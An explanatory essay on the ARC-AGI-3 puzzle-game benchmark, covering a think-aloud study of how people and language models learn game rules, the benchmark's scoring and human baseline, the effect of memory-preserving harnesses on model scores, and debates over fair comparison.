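Liu and colleagues asked people to talk while they played the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Participants had ten minutes to finish a practice game, then up to an hour for each of three more games. The instructions said that a detailed explanation mattered more than speed, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence.

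The dataset contains 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people, covering all 25 public games and about 137,000 actions. For comparison, the researchers collected 250 public records of language models playing the same games. In 150 of these, the model used a harness, software that handles its memory, tools and interaction with the game.

To find out when players learned how the games work, two of the researchers listed 354 rules, 320 of which a player needs in order to finish. One such rule is that clicking a green support removes it. Code inside the games recorded when each rule first took effect. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read the transcripts alongside the moves and marked when the player first understood each rule.

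The table compares people with models that used the Schema, VISTA or OPINE-World harness. Every row except the first includes only the 119 games that those models finished.

| What the records show | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules understood before they first took effect | 4.0% | 7.3% to 11.3% |
| Games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Games with a rule described only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |
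| False beliefs later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |

Anticipating a rule is the most direct sign of a prior in these records. In one game, a player identified a green spot as the goal before their 14th action and reached it on about the 23rd. Nothing in the game had confirmed the guess by then. Some other cases may depend less on priors, because a player can also infer a new rule from earlier levels.

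The 4% figure probably understates how often people anticipate rules. It covers only rules that players showed they had understood, and people don't mention everything they expect. The models wrote down much more of their thinking, which may be why they seem to anticipate rules more often.

The difference in analogies is too small to mean much with samples of this size, but the difference in rough descriptions is large. One player, who said an enemy was following their path, planned to lead it on a detour without working out how far behind it would stay. In the same game, a model with a harness wrote down the five rows an enemy patrolled and how many moves a round trip took. Part of this difference arises because a model that keeps notes and writes code has to be precise, while someone talking as they play does not. Still, people finished these games, so a rough account of a rule was often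 good enough to act on.

Models stated about 5 false beliefs per game and people about 0.1, mostly because the models spelled out more of what they thought. Models corrected 76% of their false beliefs and people 73%, but the human figure comes from only 15 cases, so the true rate could be well above or below that.

### Taking an object for a pipe

The player who took an object for a *Mario*-style pipe was playing BP35, a game in which gravity can pull the player's character upwards. When the object didn't work as a pipe, the player said they had thought it was one, then tried another route.

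From the moves alone, this would look like a detour, which could have been a slip or a deliberate test of an unfamiliar object. The comment shows that the player was using a semantic prior from one particular series of games. ARC-AGI-3's designers meant its abstract games to require only basic ideas about objects and space, but in about a quarter of the completed games, people still compared something with what they knew from elsewhere. Models also make such comparisons, and one compared a game to peg solitaire.

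The mistake did this player little harm. The guess gave the player something to try, and the game continued when the guess failed, unlike Dubey and colleagues' game with the princess and the hidden rewards.

This player explained the guess only after trying the object, so the recording can't prove that they had it in mind beforehand. People sometimes think of a reason for an action after taking it. The example also may not be one of the 15 false beliefs, because the researchers counted only beliefs that players had accepted, and this could have been a tentative guess.

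### Exploring while pursuing a goal

Liu and colleagues also sorted actions by purpose. People used 47% of their actions to pursue a goal, 9% to gather information, and 28% to do both at once. For example, one player tried to join two shapes while saying that they wanted to see what would happen. Because discovery and execution overlap within a single attempt, counting steps before and after a first win can separate them only approximately.

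Of the actions people took to gather information, 41% explored something unfamiliar without any particular idea to test, compared with 11% for the models. About half tested a specific idea in both groups. The difference in open-ended exploration is less certain than it looks, because another 36% of the models' information-gathering actions mixed several of these purposes, and some of those may have been open-ended exploration.

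The recordings offer a second estimate of how a player's effort divides between finding rules and using them. Once people had shown that they understood all the main rules of a level, they took another 95 actions on average to finish it, so they still had a good deal of planning and moving to do. Models with harnesses took 49. Only 228 of the 1,057 levels that people completed had enough evidence for this estimate, and the count is too low for players who understood a rule long before mentioning it. People also made 1,002 failed attempts at a goal or subgoal, about seven per game, and recovered from 916 of them.

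Players also said 79 times that they didn't understand a rule and had no explanation for it. The goal of a level was unclear to them 57 times, and in 36 of those cases they had at least one possible goal in mind. Models had at least one in 79 of 83 such cases. People were apparently more willing to keep playing without any idea of the goal, or at least less likely to put one into words.

### How far to trust the transcripts

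All these rates describe people who finished a game. Someone who gave up a game or ran out of time didn't get to play the remaining ones, and anyone who failed the practice game never started. This can inflate the correction rate considerably. Suppose 20 players each form a false belief, 10 of them correct it and finish, and the other 10 get stuck and quit. The true correction rate is 50%, but the rate calculated from finished games alone would be 100%.

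GPT-5.6 Sol's labels seem mostly right. In one check, 97 of 100 judgements about when a player understood a rule were correct, and another check found no errors in 30 labels of purpose, though a sample of 30 could contain no errors even if nearly 10% of the full set were wrong. Errors matter most for the anticipation rate. If 3% of the 1,425 judgements used to calculate it were wrong, there would be about 43 errors, and people anticipated a rule only 57 times. Not every error would make a player seem to understand too early, but the human rate is low enough that a few dozen mistakes could change it substantially.

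GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled records of its own play, and may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily than someone else's unfinished sentences. Having a different model label the same records would be a simple check of this.

Talking may change how people play. It takes time and attention, and a player who has to explain an idea may notice a flaw in it sooner. The instructions also told players not to hurry. ARC Prize has released records of people playing these games without speaking, so researchers could compare the number of actions in the two groups. The comparison would show whether talking makes players more or less efficient, but not whether the two groups had the same thoughts.

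Transcripts also leave out some of what a player knows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 12 of the 25 games through the standard interface and all 25 through an adapter that preserved more of its reasoning between turns. Its public records contained evidence that it understood 78% of the rules it met with the standard interface, but only 41% with the adapter. It is unlikely to have understood fewer rules while finishing twice as many games, so much of what it knew must be missing from the public record.

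## ARC-AGI-3 as a public test of learning without instructions

Liu and colleagues' players talked through games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the foundation, began the series in 2019 with static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The examples show what a correct answer looks like. ARC-AGI-3 has no examples, so players have to act to find out what counts as winning.

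The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The public games are easier and don't include most of the rules in the private games.

### The screen, the actions and the levels

A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The games are turn-based, so the scene changes only when the player acts, though an action can set off a short animation. Each game allows some combination of five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. A game with only arrow keys offers four choices per turn, and a game with only clicks offers 4,096.

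Every game has at least six levels, and the only feedback is that a level ends and the next one begins. The first level is easy enough that an agent acting at random sometimes wins it. Later levels keep the earlier rules and add new ones, so a player who won the first level by luck soon needs to understand why the winning actions worked. The designers ran random agents for a million steps to check that these agents couldn't win any later level.

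The designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

### Which knowledge the designers allow

The designers limit the games to four kinds of core knowledge:

1. Objects hold together, persist, collide and can hide one another.
2. Shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected, or inside one another.
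3. Things can fall, bounce and keep moving.
4. Some things act on aims.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 exclude letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as flowers or keys, and conventions such as green for "go". In effect, this masks semantics in every game but leaves the object and agency priors in place.

But they can't control what players already know. People in the think-aloud study still compared some of the games with ones they knew. The games also keep some video game conventions. Several have a bar that shrinks with every move, and at least one gives the player three lives. An adult who has played other games will probably understand both immediately, but neither is part of an infant's core knowledge.

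### From the first key press to the goal in ls20

The public game ls20 uses only the arrow keys. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe the levels of an early version in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*. Nothing on the screen is labelled, but the first level contains what the researchers call a key, a "transformer" that changes the key's shape, and an exit door.

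A player who presses an arrow key sees one figure move, which suggests that they control it. The status bar also gets shorter, which suggests a limit on moves. Neither observation reveals the goal. Going straight to the door doesn't end the level, and neither does touching the transformer, which changes the key's shape. The player has to connect the two events and return to the door once the key has the right shape. Most people in Dubey and colleagues' plain-block game faced a similar problem, because they reached the door before they had the key.

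A player can also finish this level without making the connection. Random play wins it once in 355 attempts, and someone who wanders over the transformer and then into the door will reach the next level.

The second level adds objects that refill the bar. The third gives the key a colour as well as a shape, so the rule "touch that thing, then leave" is no longer enough. In the early version, the eighth and last level showed only part of the scene. The current version has seven levels, and 6 of the 13 people who tried it finished them all.

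### The people behind the human baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. The technical report counts 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* counts 458. Participants received between $115 and $140 for attending and $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and no game-specific instructions. After 20 minutes on a game, staff asked them to wrap up, and after 30 they had to stop. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes, and people played about nine games in a session.

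About ten people tried each of 414 candidate games. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them had finished every level, and revised or dropped the rest. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games follows from that selection, so it doesn't mean that a typical person finishes a typical game. By ARC Prize's count, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at games in the public set reached the end. All ten players finished r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

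### How the score works

For each level an agent completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

The baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level on their first attempt. With an even number of people, it is the higher of the two middle counts. A baseline of 10 actions gives the following scores.

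| Agent's actions | Score by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The last row is the designers' example. But in official tests they stop an agent once it has used five times the human action count, so an agent that needed 100 actions would score zero on the level. The lowest score for a level finished within that limit is 4%.

An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, offsetting a slightly worse level elsewhere. (The published formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first has a weight of 1 and the sixth a weight of 6, out of a total of 21. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the final result is the average over all games.

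Two agents that have learned very different amounts about a game can therefore get the same score. An agent that finishes the first three of six levels at the human pace and then gets stuck, perhaps because it missed a rule introduced in level four, scores 6/21, or 29%. An agent that works out the whole game and finishes all six levels, but takes 1.87 times as many actions as people on each, also scores 29%.

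For each game, the designers estimated the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands it and compared this with the best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of actions spent finding out how the game works. It would help to separate discovery from execution, but the official score doesn't use it.

### Agents without language in the 2025 preview

In July and August 2025, ARC Prize ran a 30-day contest with three public games and three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, from the research group Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58% on the hidden games. It completed 18 levels, more than a third of the 52 in all six games, so the low percentage must reflect how many actions it used.

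StochasticGoose is a small convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning to predict which actions will change the screen. It favours those actions, and it can learn from the changes long before it wins a level. In a click game where only 40 of the 4,096 cells respond, about 99% of random clicks do nothing, but once the network finds one working button, it can try others that look similar.

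This signal's weakness is that a change on the screen isn't always progress. In an arrow-key game, walking back and forth changes the screen every time. The designers describe StochasticGoose and the runner-up, Blind Squirrel, which scored 6.71%, as informed searches meant to find a winning combination by chance.

Rudakov and colleagues' agent came third in levels solved, and it learns nothing at all. It explores each level by drawing a map of everything it has tried:

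1. It divides the screen into connected patches of a single colour and hides anything that looks like a status bar. Otherwise, the shrinking bar would make every return to the same place look new.
2. In click games, it sorts the patches into five groups by size, shape and colour, with the likeliest buttons first.
3. It records each distinct screen as a point on the map, and each action as an arrow from one point to another.
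4. If the current screen has an untried action in the best group, it tries one. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that does.
5. When no reachable screen has any left, it moves on to the next group.

The first two steps build in an object prior, since the agent treats visibly distinct patches as the things worth trying, and the remaining steps only keep records. With 4,000 actions per game, the agent solved 19 levels across the six games, while random play solved 9. A system that used GPT-4.1 to write code for playing solved 5 levels on the three hidden games, where random play solved 6.

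In full eight-hour runs, Rudakov and colleagues solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. The official run solved 12 levels on the hidden games, compared with a median of 16 in their own runs, because a bug sent the agent into a loop of resets. These runs allowed up to 96,000 actions per game. The method needs each action to have the same result every time, and it struggled from the third level of ls20 onwards, where there are too many possible screens to map. It can finish a level without representing a goal or a rule, and its map of one level does not help it in the next.

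### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize launched the full benchmark in March 2026, four leading reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the two models ARC Prize studied for recurring mistakes, also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly.

| Tested | Model | Score | Setup |
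|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Adapted |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Adapted |

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the two November scores without naming the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with an adapted setup. Claude Fable 5.2's score may not be comparable with the standard scores either, since GPT-6 Astra's two results show how much the setup affects scores.

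The best models improved faster than the rest. In early November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored slightly higher than Opus 5 on the static puzzles, but its score on the games was about a quarter of Opus 5's. These games evidently require more than working out a rule from examples, though forgetting can also lower a model's score.

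Smaller systems improved too. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that the winning entries can run without an internet connection. Tufa Labs had scored 12.58% in the preview, which used different games. By June 2026 it had turned to pretrained models. ARC Prize (2026) describes its entry that month, The Duck, as a small open language model that played by writing and running Python.

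### What a harness adds

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores came from the same model playing the same games through different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long (compaction).

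This matters because an ordinary request discards a model's reasoning once it has answered. On its 40th turn, a model might have a note that it went left but no record of the idea it was testing. The screens also take up a lot of room, since 250 of them would come to about a million tokens at one token per cell.

As the reasoning setting increased from medium to maximum, Astra's score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% with the standard harness and stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% with the adapter. Thinking longer on each turn evidently helped most when the model had lost its earlier thoughts. A player who forgets a rule has to discover it again, so the standard score measures memory as well as task discovery.

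Other harnesses help in different ways. Schema adds the program-writing and planning described earlier. A harness from Duke University lets the model run code to search its own history. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, puts one model in charge of several others. The lead model does not interact with the game directly and receives only short written summaries, which keeps its record from filling up. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system in which the model stores memories, writes reusable skills and revises its own instructions as it plays.

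A record of past moves may provide much of the benefit on its own. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research in which an agent kept its history in an external log and looked up only the relevant parts. The agent scored about as well as Schema and another specialised harness while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens.

A harness can also contain its designer's knowledge of the games. ARC Prize published one to demonstrate this, which scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. In a less extreme case, the Duke team built its harness around three public games. On a version of another public game, tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and zero without it. On bp35, also not one of the three, it scored zero with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes from such cases that models could already read the screens well enough, and that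 hand-built strategies don't carry over to unfamiliar games.

The first conclusion seems right, at least for tr87. The second does not apply to every harness. The Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's reasoning but adds no advice about how to play, raised Astra's score on games that outside developers hadn't seen.

### The dispute over memory

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to how ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction.

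The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI's figure comes from the easier public games, while the official leaderboard uses the semi-private ones, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better. The tripling of OpenAI's score is sounder evidence, because both of its figures are for the same games.

ARC Prize first replied that a standard method keeps comparisons fair. Chollet then ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

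That line can be hard to apply. In the Hacker News discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the makers' claim that Arcgentica wasn't specific to the benchmark. Chollet replied that its prompts showed it was entirely specific. By September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* included results from both the standard harness and the adapter, which is more informative than including only one.

### Squared scores and the choice of player

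Critics of the scoring point out that squaring makes a slow success look like a failure. An agent that finishes every level in twice as many actions as a human scores 25%. The designers reply that an unsquared ratio would give it 50%, which they think is too generous to a player far from human efficiency. They also say they want to penalise agents for trying everything.

Squaring leaves scores of 0% and 100% unchanged but lowers those in between, which makes progress look more sudden. If an agent goes from taking three times as many actions as the human baseline to taking the same number, its score rises from 11% to 100%, while the unsquared ratio would rise from 33% to 100%.

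The choice of human baseline matters for the same reason. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at the launch that the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and that no level could earn more than 100%. Someone who took 1.5 times as many actions as that player on every level would have scored 44%. An agent that was far better than that player on most levels would still have scored below 100% if it was slightly worse on one.

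ARC Prize changed both rules soon afterwards. It switched the baseline to the median player because one lucky choice early in a level could set a standard that others had no fair chance of matching. It also raised the cap to 115%. It estimated that the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores, which was a lot for models scoring under 1% but can't explain the later rise in scores.

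The median is still a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who didn't complete the level. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished it, so the baseline for its last level comes from those two. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves over a whole game.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it averaged 51.7% fewer actions than people. That comparison includes only people who had worked out the level. Because of the cap, the benchmark can no longer measure how far ahead of them a model is.

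### Did people and models start with the same information?

ARC Prize maintains that neither humans nor models had an information advantage, since both got the same opening prompt and a list of available actions. The models' prompt says that they are playing a game and that their goal is to win. Like the dollar that Dubey and colleagues offered for finishing, this shows players that the game has a goal but not what the goal is.

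The conditions differed in other ways. People saw each screen as a picture, while models received it as text. People could remember what they had thought a minute earlier, but the official setup initially made this hard for models. Someone playing their ninth game of the session also knew that the first level would be easy and that later ones would add rules, but the models' prompt does not include this information.

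Models had more time to think than people did. Only actions count towards the score, so a model can reason at length before each one. People had a 30-minute limit and a reason to finish quickly, since they could then earn $5 on the next game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. People cost roughly $17 per game, including their attendance fee.

Neither people nor models had much reason to save actions. ARC Prize paid people for finishing, and OpenAI notes that models don't know how they will be scored and can't see their score. Some people did restart levels they had solved to finish them in fewer actions, so at least a few seem to have cared about efficiency. A person or model that takes ten extra actions out of curiosity gets a worse score without having misunderstood anything.

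The designers' broader answer is that people at the testing centre can play without a briefing, so a generally intelligent system should be able to as well. This is a good reason not to give models hints about the games, but a weaker reason to withhold memory, because every person who plays can use their own.

### What pretrained models bring to the games

StochasticGoose had to learn during play what responds to a click. A pretrained language model starts with what people have written about games, including that games have goals, that levels get harder, and that an object that changes another object probably has a purpose.

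The models that scored under 1% in March had also learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so having read about games was clearly not enough. A prior helps only if the player can test it, remember the result and act on it, and the later models were better at this. Astra, for instance, wrote the rules of a game as short logical statements and invented its own usable shorthand for tracking them, whereas EMPA's designers had to supply its language for rules.

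The companies may also have trained their models on similar games. The technical report suggests that companies may have trained models on puzzles like those in the older benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for the numbers in a puzzle even though the prompt didn't specify which colour each number represented. ARC-AGI-3's private games prevent a model from recalling a solution, but a company can still generate thousands of similar games and train on them.

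The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes some evidence of this from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, though two games are too few to confirm it. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's gains to better reasoning.

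If Ning is right, Opus 5 had a strong prior about puzzle games, which helped when a game was typical and hurt when it wasn't. People have such priors too, and ARC Prize's adult players had presumably played other video games. But a company can train a model with this particular benchmark in mind.

The results therefore show that priors learned from human data, together with reasoning and memory, can be enough for models to learn new games in as few actions as people who solve them need. They don't show that the models share people's expectations. To test this, researchers could alter the private games so that similar-looking objects behave differently, or so that distinct objects do nothing, and see whether models and people slow down in the same places.
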